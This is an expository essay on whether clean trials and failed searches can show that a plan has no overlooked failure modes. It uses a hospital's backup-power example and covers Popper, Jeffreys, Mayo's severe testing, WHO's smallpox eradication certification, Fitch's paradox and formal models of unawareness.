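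Popper objected that Carnap's new measure, instance confirmation, does not measure how well the law itself is confirmed. If a flock contains 1,000 white swans and one black one, "all swans are white" is false, yet its instance confirmation is close to 1. For "all tossed pennies show heads", the value is one half. These values are reasonable for the next swan and the next penny, so Carnap's measure may be enough for someone who has to get through one night on backup power, but it does not settle whether anything is missing from the list, which is what the board member asked.

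Popper also reports a problem that Joseph Agassi found with Carnap's theory. When Popper was writing, everything anyone had observed had happened before 1 January 1965. On Carnap's theory, as such evidence accumulates, the probability that any given event happens before that date approaches 1, even for future events. The hospital's trials likewise all took place before the next software update, and counting instances does not show which of their shared properties will last.

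### Starting above zero

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, concluded that the problem lay in the prior. In 1939 he proposed giving half the prior probability to the law and spreading the other half evenly over the remaining success rates. Lee and Pawitan show that the law then has a probability of 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes.

The calculation works for any prior q on "never fails". If the claim is true, a clean record of n trials is certain. If it is false, and all other success rates are equally likely, the record has probability 1/(n+1). Bayes' theorem then gives

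P(never fails | n successes) = q(n+1)/(qn+1)

| Prior for "never fails" | After 1,000 clean trials | Probability that the next million trials all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0.001 |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Two engineers with the same 1,000 results can therefore disagree about the chance that the next million trials will pass without a failure. One can put it at 0.001 and the other at 0.999 solely because they gave "never fails" different probabilities at the start.

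In the 1960s the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka obtained a positive prior in another way. He divided the probability first among statements about which kinds of thing exist, and then among individuals. In the simplest version, a hospital considering only successes and failures would give one third each to "there are only successes", "there are only failures" and "there are both". "Never fails" then starts at one third, even if the trials go on for ever.

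The figures in the table also depend on how the rest of the prior is spread. An even spread puts most of its weight on systems that fail often, and 1,000 clean trials count heavily against those. Suppose the only alternative to "never fails" is that the system fails once in a million trials. A clean record of 1,000 then has a probability of 0.999 under the alternative as well, and a prior of 0.5 rises only to 0.50025. This case is closer to the hospital's, since the engineers would probably have noticed a common failure mode long ago. (What a number of clean trials establishes about a failure rate is a separate question, which belongs to the theory of testing.)

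### Popper and Miller's proof

If "never fails" has a prior probability above zero, trials without a failure make it more probable. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) argued that even then nobody has learned anything by induction. They remarked that such proofs had been appearing since Hume without effect.

Let h be a hypothesis and e the evidence, and let the support e gives h be the rise in its probability, P(h | e) − P(h). h is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not e", and the support e gives h is the sum of the support it gives these two statements. Since "h or e" follows from e, its probability rises to 1. The probability of "h or not e" never rises and normally falls, because the statement would be true if e were false, and the evidence rules that out. Popper and Miller call "h or not e" the part of the hypothesis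 that goes beyond the evidence. They conclude that evidence supports only what follows deductively from it and counts against the rest.

The hospital's first trial illustrates this, using Jeffreys's prior. Let h be "never fails" and e "the first trial succeeds".

| Statement | Before the trial | After it succeeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: the system never fails | 0.500 | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| h or e (here the same as e) | 0.750 | 1.000 | +0.250 |
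| h or not e | 0.750 | 0.667 | −0.083 |

The arithmetic is correct, and critics have mostly attacked the description of "h or not e". Here this statement means "if the first trial succeeds, the system never fails". The prediction that the second trial succeeds follows from h and goes beyond the evidence of the first trial, but it does not follow from "h or not e" alone. The first success raises the probability of this prediction from 0.75 to 0.89. It therefore supports a claim about an unobserved trial, which is what most people mean by induction.

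According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the step for this kind of reason. Many consequences of h follow only from the two parts together. Popper and Miller admitted this in 1987 but thought it missed the point, and challenged believers in induction to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence. The challenge is reasonable, but their proof still needs a definition that works, and the one they give leaves out the second trial.

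Eells, in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988), criticized the other term in the sum, the support for "h or e". He constructed two cases with identical deductive relations between evidence and hypothesis but different probabilities. The support for "h or e" was 0.3 in one case and 0.1 in the other. Deduction alone cannot explain the difference, so support for a statement that follows from the evidence need not be purely deductive.

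### What justifies the prior

If Popper and Miller's proof fails, an unbroken record can support the claim "never fails", provided that claim has a prior probability above zero. Lee and Pawitan question what could justify Jeffreys's prior of one half, and prefer to use no prior. They instead use a statistical measure they call confidence, which is not a probability in the standard mathematical sense. But after a single sunrise, their method gives complete confidence that the sun will always rise. No board would accept one successful start as grounds for complete confidence in a generator, so their method is hard to apply here.

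Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had suggested in 1921 that simpler laws should have higher prior probabilities. There are infinitely many possible laws, but they can all have positive probabilities if these shrink fast enough, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. Popper objected that a simple law is often a special case of a more complicated one. Every circle is an ellipse, so "all planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "all planets move in ellipses". A defender can instead compare circles with non-circular ellipses. These exclude each other, so the probability calculus allows either to be more probable. Popper thought the non-circular ellipses must still be more probable because they cover more possibilities, but this assumes that each possibility has the same weight, which Wrinch and Jeffreys rejected.

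Popper also tried to show that giving a law a positive prior probability leads to absurdity. Jeffreys had proved that if a law has a positive prior and its predictions keep coming true, the probability that the next one will come true must approach 1. Popper replied that another law always fits all the results so far but predicts a failure next, so by the same reasoning the failure should also be nearly certain. He overlooked that this requires a different rival law at each trial. These rivals exclude one another, so their priors cannot add up to more than 1 and must approach zero.

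The probability calculus therefore permits a positive prior. Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability who taught in the department Popper founded, argued in 1973 that the logical probability of laws need not be zero, and the BSPS obituary *Colin Howson (1945-2020)* credits him with removing an essential part of Popper's philosophy. But permitting a positive prior does not justify it. Howson's *Hume's theorem* (2013) argues that the calculus itself supports Hume's conclusion and offers no purely probabilistic way to justify induction. The engineers can calculate correctly from a prior of 0.5 or 0.01, but they have to get that prior from outside the calculus.

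Norton thinks they should get their support from facts about the hospital. On his material theory of induction, particular facts justify each inference. Darwin, for example, reasoned by analogy from pigeon breeding to natural selection. The analogy was justified because animals in general have heritable traits that affect their survival, whether the selection is artificial or natural, and it needed no general rule about analogies. Russell, Reichenbach and Popper all assumed that induction needs a universal rule. Norton argues that Popper's regress depends on this assumption, because it begins with the demand to justify such a rule.

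The hospital therefore needs a reason to treat 1,000 clean trials as evidence about the next one. The reason may be that the machines are the same, the fuel comes from the same supplier, and parts of this kind wear out slowly. These facts make the record informative about the engines. They give little reason to rely on it for the controllers after a software update, even though the number of clean trials has not changed.

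A sceptic will ask what justifies these facts. Norton answers that other facts support them, and that in a mature science these relations of support form a network that rests on no first principle. He argues in a separate book that the network contains no harmful circle or endless regress. This may not satisfy someone who doubts all inductive support at once, but the hospital's board does not doubt that diesel burns or that batteries lose charge.

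Norton's account leaves a difficulty specific to completeness claims. The engineers can explain why their trials bear on worn bearings or bad fuel, and they can estimate how likely the trials were to reveal a fault that someone has described. They cannot do the same for a fault nobody has described, because they do not know which facts about the hospital would have made it appear.

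## When a failed search is evidence that nothing is there

How strongly a failed search suggests that nothing is there depends on how likely the searchers were to find the thing if it was there. Rumsfeld treated the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as another way of making his point about unknown unknowns. The slogan is a useful warning against trusting a poor search, but taken literally it is wrong about any search that had a real chance of succeeding.

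### The probability that remains

Suppose the maker of the hospital's transfer switch warns that some of its switches have a cracked spring. The engineers give their own switch a 0.3 probability of having one. A technician takes the cover off, examines the spring and finds no crack. Detection power is the probability that a search would find its target if the target were there. For this inspection, it is 0.9. Assume the technician never reports a crack in a sound spring.

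Write p for the prior probability of a crack and d for the detection power. The technician can find nothing in two ways. Either the spring is cracked and the technician misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the spring is sound, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd, so the probability that the spring is cracked after all is

P(crack | nothing found) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

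With p = 0.3 and d = 0.9, this is 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. If the technician had only glanced through a gap in the cover, d would be 0.2 and the result 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26.

A failed search therefore lowers the probability whenever d is above zero and p is neither 0 nor 1. The slogan is literally true only when d is zero, as when the technician inspects the wrong switch. (If the technician sometimes reports cracks in sound springs, a clean report lowers the probability only if a report of a crack is more likely for a cracked spring than for a sound one.)

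If a successful search would be evidence that something exists, a failed one must be at least some evidence that it doesn't. Before the careful inspection, the engineers have a 0.27 probability of finding a crack, which would make them certain there is one, and a 0.73 probability of finding nothing, which would lower the probability of a crack from 0.3 to about 0.04. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 0.3, so if one result would raise the probability, the other has to lower it.

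### Repetition and shared blind spots

Ten glances can be as informative as one careful inspection. If each glance has a 0.2 chance of revealing a crack that is there, regardless of what the others found, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If all ten find nothing, the probability of a crack falls from 0.3 to about 0.04.

This calculation depends on the glances being independent. Suppose one fifth of the possible cracks are on the back of the spring, where nobody looking through the gap can see them, and each glance has a 0.2 chance of revealing any other crack.

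| Number of glances | Probability of a crack if every crack is visible | Probability if one fifth are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.082 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.079 |

The figure in the last column never falls below 0.06/0.76, or 0.079, because repeating the same inspection cannot reveal a crack on the back of the spring. Sending ten different technicians to look through the same gap does not help either, since none of them can see the back. Getting below 0.079 requires taking the spring out to inspect that side.

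Searches that share a false assumption can all miss the same thing, as happened with yellow fever. In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Commission agreed to help eradicate the disease worldwide. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the official history of smallpox eradication, the planners assumed that people caught yellow fever only from *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes that had bitten a human patient, and that a few urban centres kept the disease going. Doctors in Colombia had already seen people catch it in the forest in 1907. When it broke out in the same place in 1916, investigators found no *Aedes aegypti* there and assumed that the diagnosis was wrong. Fred Soper did not draw attention to "jungle yellow fever" until the 1930s, and at about the same time surveys found antibodies in forest monkeys. Because the virus also lived in animals,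 clearing towns of mosquitoes could not eradicate it, and further searches of the towns would not have revealed the mistake.

### Sober on fossils and fishing nets

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable given A than given B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In his main example, the fossil record, he asks whether, if finding a fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they have a common ancestor, failing to find one is evidence that they do not.

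Suppose that intermediate animals certainly lived if two species share an ancestor, but had only a 0.01 probability of living if they do not, and that palaeontologists have a 0.01 chance of finding a fossil of such animals if they lived. The probability of finding a fossil is then 0.01 given common ancestry and 0.0001 given separate ancestry, so a find favours common ancestry by 100 to 1. The probability of finding nothing is 0.99 given common ancestry and 0.9999 given separate ancestry, so a failed search favours separate ancestry by only 1.01 to 1. The missing fossil is evidence against a common ancestor, but so weak that a biologist can reasonably ignore it. If palaeontologists had a 0.9 chance of finding a fossil, its absence would favour separate ancestry by about 10 to 1.

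Finding no crack multiplies the odds that the spring is sound by 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for the careful inspection and 1.25 for the glance. Engineers who disagree about the prior can still agree on these factors.

Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that small fish escape. Someone who uses it and catches only large fish learns nothing about whether the lake has small ones. Sober calls this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way people gather observations limits what they can observe. If the hospital's test lasts an hour, it will likewise miss a software fault that locks the controllers only after six hours.

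Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence when people strongly expected to find something. Geologists who study the distant past often argue from absence, but they rarely expect evidence to survive. Brewer thinks these arguments are justified because they lead researchers to investigate assumptions related to the hypothesis, such as what might have destroyed the traces. The objection works against a rule that requires a high expectation, but the formula has no such threshold. When d is low, a failed search is still weak evidence. Brewer's account gives a good reason to investigate why a search found nothing, but that is different from a reason to believe that nothing is there.

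### Mayo's severe tests

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have revealed the claim's flaws if it had any. Under her 1996 version, quoted in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, a pass is severe to the extent that it would be very improbable if the claim were false. In her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the opposite case, in which the test would probably not have revealed the flaws.

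When a search can only find something or find nothing, the severity of a pass equals the search's detection power, the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. When the result is a measurement, severity and power can differ. The Bactra Review's reviewer of *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* admits to having confused them. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) traces long-running disputes about statistical tests to confusion over how error probabilities calculated before an experiment bear on conclusions drawn after it.

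Suppose the engineers claim that the batteries last more than five minutes. They measure the running time with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one minute, and they set a pass mark of six minutes. They know in advance that batteries lasting five minutes or less would fail this test with a probability of at least 0.84. If the measurement then comes out at eight minutes, severity depends on the probability that such batteries would have given a lower reading, which is at least 0.998. The claim has therefore passed a more severe test than the pass mark alone would suggest.

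Sober and Mayo agree that a result is not evidence for a claim if it was just as likely whether or not the claim was true, but they disagree about weak tests. On Sober's analysis, one glance at the spring is slight evidence that it is sound. Mayo, in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), argues that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done little or nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. Her requirement comes in degrees, so part of the dispute is about when to use the word "evidence". Ten independent glances have a combined detection power of 0.89, and she could count them together as a fairly severe test.

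Mayo and those who measure evidence by likelihood ratios also disagree about whether it matters how a result was obtained. Suppose one engineer plans twenty trials to estimate how often the generators start, and another keeps going until the record looks good and happens to stop at twenty. If their records are identical, the likelihood ratios are too, so by that measure the evidence is equally strong. Mayo considers the second record weaker evidence, because someone who can choose when to stop is more likely to get a good-looking record from unreliable generators.

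Neither approach gives the probability that the spring is sound. Mayo intends this. Her *Severe Testing* (2019) separates the aim of finding well-tested claims from that of finding highly probable ones. If the engineers start with a 0.999 probability that the spring is cracked, a clean inspection with a detection power of 0.9 only lowers it to 0.99. The claim that the spring is sound has then passed a fairly severe test but is almost certainly false. If they start with a 0.001 probability of a crack and never inspect the spring, the same claim is highly probable but untested. A hospital board deciding whether to replace the switch needs to know the probability and whether it comes from an inspection or only from the prior.

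Severe testing is hardest to apply to broad claims. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravitation passed tests that it would also have passed if general relativity were true, so those tests did not severely test the theory as a whole. They could still be severe tests of a narrower claim, such as that the theory predicts a certain planet's position to within a certain error. "Nothing is missing from the list" is a very broad claim. It could be false in many ways, and a trial would be more likely to reveal some of them than others.

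### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. This was a claim that no case remained among more than four billion people, and it has held up. It is a strong example of how failed searches can justify the claim that something does not exist.

WHO's experts defined eradication as the end of clinical illness caused by variola, the smallpox virus. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the same history, explains why they could look for sick people instead of the virus. Variola had no animal reservoir and did not lie dormant in people who had recovered, and infections without symptoms were rare and did not spread. So if smallpox was still circulating, someone had to be visibly ill. The same definition would not work for tuberculosis or plague.

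The chapter has a page headed with the slogan about absence of evidence, and the warning was justified here. Officials in some countries hid cases because they feared punishment, and WHO learned of a serious outbreak in a refugee camp in West Bengal in 1971 only because an American epidemiologist recognised smallpox in a television news film. Routine reports had low detection power, so WHO organised active searches. In the last countries to become free of smallpox, teams searched the whole country house by house several times, showing people a picture of the disease and asking whether they had seen it. From 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case, and nobody ever collected it.

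The organisers also measured how good the searches were. Each month, assessors revisited up to a tenth of the places to check the searchers' work, and asked people whether they knew about the reward. About 70 per cent of survivors of the severe Asian form had permanent facial scars, so teams examined children's faces. A team that found no scars even among children old enough to have had smallpox had probably not looked properly. The age of the youngest scarred child showed when the disease had last been present. In Syria, such surveys revealed cases that nobody had reported at the time.

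Variola minor, the milder form of smallpox, left few scars. In Somalia, only 7 per cent of patients had five or more scars a year after recovery. The teams there looked for chickenpox, which people easily confuse with smallpox, because they reasoned that a system that could find most chickenpox would probably find smallpox too. WHO's laboratories tested more than 4,000 specimens a year in 1978 and 1979, and none collected in the field after October 1977 contained variola.

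Countries had to wait at least two years after their last known case of smallpox before they could be certified free of it. Experts chose this period somewhat arbitrarily in 1967, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers had discovered outbreaks up to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. A longer wait also makes hidden transmission easier to detect, because the disease survives only by infecting new people. If each round of infection takes three weeks, two years contain about 35 rounds. Even if health workers had only a 0.1 chance of noticing each round, independently of the others, the probability of missing all 35 would be 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025.

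The chances would not be independent if smallpox survived in a district that no health worker visited. WHO therefore sent independent commissions to inspect the areas with the poorest records or the highest risk. The first, in South America, was chaired by a senior Brazilian health official and did superficial work, and WHO changed the procedure. It recruited members for the Indonesian commission from neighbouring countries, and some of them arrived convinced that cases were still occurring. Each commission could examine only a tiny part of a population. Its task was to decide whether the local system would have detected smallpox if transmission had occurred in the previous two years, which is very close to Mayo's requirement.

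The case still rested on the assumption that the virus had nowhere else to live. Investigators, remembering yellow fever, traced thousands of outbreaks and never found an animal source. A Moscow laboratory reported viruses indistinguishable from variola in 4 of 61 wild animals from Zaire, but a laboratory in Atlanta found none in 930. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* concludes that the most likely explanation was contamination in the Moscow laboratory, which also handled smallpox specimens.

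The two-year rule had one known failure, which WHO learned of only in 1984. In the 1960s smallpox broke out in northern China about six years after the last reported cases there. Traditional practitioners protected people by deliberately infecting them with material from smallpox patients. They appear to have kept some of this material in sealed jars with honey and renewed it each year by infecting family members. Two years without a reported case would not have ruled out such a source. By 1980, however, about fifteen years had passed since the last of these outbreaks.

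### The infection in Birmingham

In August 1978, a medical photographer named Janet Parker fell ill with smallpox in Birmingham, England, ten months after the last natural case, which was in Somalia. She had not been abroad in the previous year, but she worked at the university's medical school, on the floor above a laboratory that held the virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered, and health workers traced and vaccinated their contacts before it spread further.

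Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, considered five possible sources of the infection, including the laboratory and virus surviving from a 1966 outbreak, but reached no definite conclusion about how it occurred. A court later dismissed a prosecution of the university. According to the foreword to the published report, the route of infection remained unexplained.

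WHO treated the outbreak like an imported case in a country that had long been free of smallpox. In 1971 the experts had defined eradication as the end of natural transmission, not the destruction of every sample of the virus, and they had allowed for contained importations. Because this definition already excluded such cases, WHO was not evading refutation in the way Popper prohibited. Laboratory escape was also a known risk, since two people had died after one in London in 1973.

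WHO never certified that laboratories were free of forgotten smallpox virus, and its attempt to count the stocks shows why. WHO identified at least 74 laboratories that held the virus in 1975, and 57 of them had destroyed or transferred their stocks by July 1977. But virologists in several other laboratories found the virus after declaring in good faith that they had none, and in 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. An unlabelled tube can sit in a freezer for decades without making anyone ill, and nobody knew how likely a laboratory director was to overlook one.

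WHO kept looking for smallpox after it was declared eradicated. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year programme intended partly to allay fears that the disease might return. The programme included continued surveillance for monkeypox in West and Central Africa.

### Searching without a description

The smallpox searchers knew what the disease looked like, and even a villager could compare a suspected case with a picture. Their search was limited, because smallpox infected only people and, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, could not persist in isolated populations of fewer than 200,000. They also had a good idea of how likely their methods were to find a case, because they had tested those methods on old scars, chickenpox and earlier outbreaks.

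A search for an unconsidered failure mode has no description of its target. Its domain is only partly bounded. A hospital's plan, for example, covers one building, but nobody has listed all the circumstances that might arise there. The search's detection power is also unknown, because a search that is good at finding cracked springs may be useless for finding software faults, and nobody knows which of these the unconsidered failure mode resembles.

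People can still find things they have not described. Surveillance for smallpox led to the discovery of human monkeypox in Zaire in 1970, because its rash looked like the one health workers were seeking. Similarly, if the lights go out when the hospital cuts the mains, the engineers learn that something is wrong even if no one had thought of that fault. But if the lights stay on, the trial's detection power for a fault they have never imagined could be anything from, say, 0 to 0.9. A prior of 0.3 that such a fault exists would then become a probability between 0.04 and 0.30, and the engineers would have to know something about the fault to narrow that range.

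## Why no one can name an overlooked possibility, and how one can still infer that there are some

Anyone can verify "there are white ravens" by catching one, and the raven stays white when caught. "There is a failure mode that nobody has considered" is also an existence claim, but nobody can verify it by giving an example, because describing a failure mode means considering it. Once the hospital's engineers had traced the blackout to the software update, they could use that fault to show that there had been a failure mode nobody at the hospital had thought of, but not that there still was one.

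Adding a date makes the claim verifiable by example, like the one about ravens. In March the engineers can verify that on 1 January there was a failure mode they had not considered, because finding it in March does not change what they had thought of by January. But the board wants to know whether the engineers are overlooking anything now, and once they find an example, they are no longer overlooking it.

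The engineers can sometimes come close to verifying the claim about the present. Suppose the lights go out on a Tuesday and they correctly rule out every entry on their list. They then know the plan has a failure mode they have not thought of, and they can refer to it as "whatever caused Tuesday's blackout", but they still cannot describe it well enough to guard against it.

### Vagrant predicates

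The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2008), in *Vagueness*, calls a predicate vagrant if it applies to something although nobody can identify anything to which it applies. In symbols, F is vagrant if and only if

(∃u)Fu is true, while Fu₀ is false for every specifically identified u₀.

One of Rescher's examples is "a person whom everyone has utterly forgotten". There must be many such people, but anyone who identifies one has remembered that person. Other examples are a question that nobody ever formulates and a grain of sand that nobody ever notices. Rescher allows that we can refer to such things indirectly. We can speak of whoever made Caesar's breakfast on the Ides of March without knowing who it was, just as the engineers can speak of whatever caused Tuesday's blackout.

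Rescher used the idea to address an old paradox about how many grains of sand make a heap. He proposed that an exact number separates heaps from smaller collections, but that nobody can ever identify it. Other philosophers deny that such a number exists, but they can still accept that there are forgotten people.

Two claims about knowledge are easy to confuse here. With K for "someone knows that", they are

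K(∃x)Fx: someone knows that something is F.

(∃x)KFx: there is a particular thing that someone knows to be F.

Knowing that somebody is in the Library of Congress is different from knowing who is there. In *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), Rescher adds the example of speed limits. We know that they have saved lives, but nobody can say whose. If F is vagrant, we can know that something is F, but there is no particular thing that we know to be F.

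Rescher also argues that there must be facts nobody knows. Suppose one person does not know fact A and another does not know fact B. Then neither of them knows "A and B". If everybody is ignorant of at least one fact, joining these facts gives a fact that nobody knows.

Rescher's argument establishes that there are unknown facts, but not that any of them is a way for the hospital's plan to fail. Different people may know the separate parts of a combined fact that nobody knows as a whole. For example, the fuel supplier may know that its depot floods, while only the hospital knows that its plan relies on deliveries during a flood. Together, these facts describe a failure mode that neither has considered. But if an engineer doesn't know the night porter's birthday and the porter doesn't know the capacity of the fuel tank, nobody is in danger because of it.

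### Fitch's proof

In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that nobody can know of a particular truth both that it is true and that nobody ever knows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the earliest version in 1945. Sixty years later, scholars discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church.

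Let p be any statement, and let Kp mean that someone at some time knows p. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone knows that p is true and that nobody ever knows p: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so Kp and K¬Kp.
3. Nobody can know something false, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other, so the supposition is false. Since the argument uses only logic and general principles about knowledge, the supposition could not have been true.

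The paradox comes from combining this result with the view that every truth is knowable. If p were a truth that nobody ever knows, "p is true and nobody ever knows it" would also be a truth, and so would be knowable, which the proof rules out. Anyone who thinks every truth is knowable must therefore accept that every truth is known by someone at some time, which is absurd.

Philosophers who tie truth to what people could in principle verify have tried to escape this conclusion, for example by changing the rules of logic. Robert Nozick rejected the second step, but others have constructed versions of the paradox that do not use it. Replacing knowledge with rational belief produces related paradoxes.

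Fitch's proof doesn't prevent anyone from knowing that there are unknown truths. The number of raindrops that fell on the hospital's roof last night was either odd or even. Nobody counted them, and nobody will ever know which it was. So one of the two statements, "the number was odd" and "the number was even", is a truth that nobody will ever know, and we know this without knowing which statement it is. The proof's first step requires a particular statement p, and "there is some truth that nobody ever knows" doesn't specify one.

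Fan (2023) proves a similar result in a formal logic in *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths*, and cites the philosopher Cook's view that we may know that there are unknowable truths even if we cannot know that any particular sentence is one. Fan also points out that whether a truth is unknown or unknowable depends on the person. For example, Ann cannot know both that it is raining and that she does not know it is raining, but Bob can.

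Anyone can wonder which of the two answers about the raindrops is true, but the engineers had never thought of the software fault.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

In decision theory, a person's awareness is the set of possibilities that the person can consider, whether or not the person believes them. Standard models begin with a set Ω of states. Each state completely describes one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. For example, the event "the controllers lock" contains every state in which they lock. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E has occurred.

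Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can represent someone who has failed to foresee something. One of their examples is a person who hires a builder without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the person is unaware of E, and assume three things about it:

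- *Plausibility*: someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- *KU introspection*: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event E.
- *AU introspection*: someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Standard models also usually assume necessitation, which means that people know whatever is true in every state. With ¬ for "not" and ∅ for the empty set, the four assumptions give

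U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

so there is no state in which anyone is unaware of anything.

Suppose that the engineers are unaware of the software fault. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that they do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of the fault. But by KU introspection, they do not know in any state that they are unaware of it, so "the engineers do not know that they are unaware of the software fault" is true in every state. By necessitation, they know this statement, which contradicts what plausibility implied.

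Dekel and colleagues then replaced necessitation with the weaker assumption that someone who is aware of a possibility knows obvious truths about it, such as "if the controllers lock, the controllers lock". Under this assumption, anyone in a standard model who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They traced the problem to the model's use of each state as both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the person's own description. The analyst's states can mention the software fault, but the engineers' own states should leave it out. Dekel and colleagues sketched a model that avoids the contradiction by using separate subjective states, in which a statement about the fault is neither true nor false.

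Under the axioms that Dekel and colleagues proposed, no one can know which specific event they are unaware of. To show why this matters, they described a model in which Dr Watson does not realise that a silent night means there was no intruder. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. On a silent night, Watson seems unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, but in the model he is also aware that he is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues found this unreasonable, although they thought it quite plausible that Watson could know he was unaware of something.

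Later authors dispute how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one of them but can represent the other two. In *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), Rathke keeps the standard model and revises necessitation, arguing that unaware people violate it anyway.

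### A logic for people who know they are missing something

Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* gives examples of people who know that they are unaware of something. One is a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist because the specialist is aware of treatments that the doctor has never considered. The doctor cannot name those treatments, because naming them would require being aware of them.

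Halpern and Rêgo extended an earlier logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, which assigns each person a set of sentences they are aware of. A person explicitly knows a sentence if they are aware of it and it is true in every state they consider possible. Because awareness applies to sentences, a person can be aware of one sentence and unaware of another that is true in exactly the same states. Dekel and colleagues had ruled this out by assuming that only the set of states matters.

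The extension allows sentences that begin with "there is a sentence such that". With X for "explicitly knows" and A for "is aware of", the doctor's position is

X(∃x ¬Ax)

which means that the doctor explicitly knows that there is a sentence of which the doctor is unaware. In another example, an investor knows that a broker is aware of something the investor is not. The broker is in fact aware that Amazon will announce a large rise in earnings, but the investor's knowledge does not depend on having thought of that announcement.

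This logic had a flaw, which Halpern and Rêgo repaired in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009). It could describe people who knew they were aware of everything and people who knew they were not, but not people who were unsure. They had assumed that people know what they are aware of, so a person was aware of the same sentences in every state the person considered possible. The language was also the same in every state. If a sentence was missing from the person's awareness in one of those states, it was therefore missing in all of them, and the person knew that something was missing.

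Halpern and Rêgo solved this by letting the language vary from state to state. The hospital's engineers can then consider two states possible, one whose language contains only sentences they are aware of and one whose language contains more. They can wonder whether there are extra sentences without knowing what those sentences would be. The logic shows that their doubt is consistent, but not whether they have a reason for it.

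### Induction from past surprises and other people's blind spots

In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2012) look for that reason in experience. They model a game as a branching tree of moves by the players and by Nature, whose moves represent chance events such as storms. A player who is unaware of some branches perceives a smaller game without them. The player believes a statement if it is true at every point in the smaller game that the player can't rule out as the current one. Such a belief can be false, because the real game may be on a missing branch. Players can discover new branches but never forget old ones.

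Their Proposition 3 states that players can never believe there are propositions they are unaware of. To evaluate "there is a proposition of which I am unaware", players can only check the propositions that can be expressed in the game as they perceive it, and they are aware of all of these. Players in this model therefore always believe they are aware of everything, even if they have just been wrong about that.

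Grant and Quiggin note that the result depends on how one represents unawareness. It does not hold in a model like Fagin and Halpern's, which separates implicit from explicit knowledge. The investor who knows that the broker is aware of something more would be a counterexample. Proposition 3 therefore describes what players can deduce in a model that removes branches from the game, and real people may be able to believe more.

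Even in that model, a player can use induction. Grant and Quiggin say that a player's past supports a statement if the player believes it was true at some earlier time and does not believe it was ever false before. Proposition 4 states that once a player has become aware of something new, the player's past supports "there is a proposition of which I am unaware". Everyone has had such surprises. The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related induction from scientists' past failures to think of rival theories.

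In the second kind of induction, a player's belief that something is true of every other player is a reason to think it is true of that player too. Proposition 5 applies this to two-player games. If one player believes the other is unaware of some proposition, induction supports the conclusion that the first player is also unaware of something.

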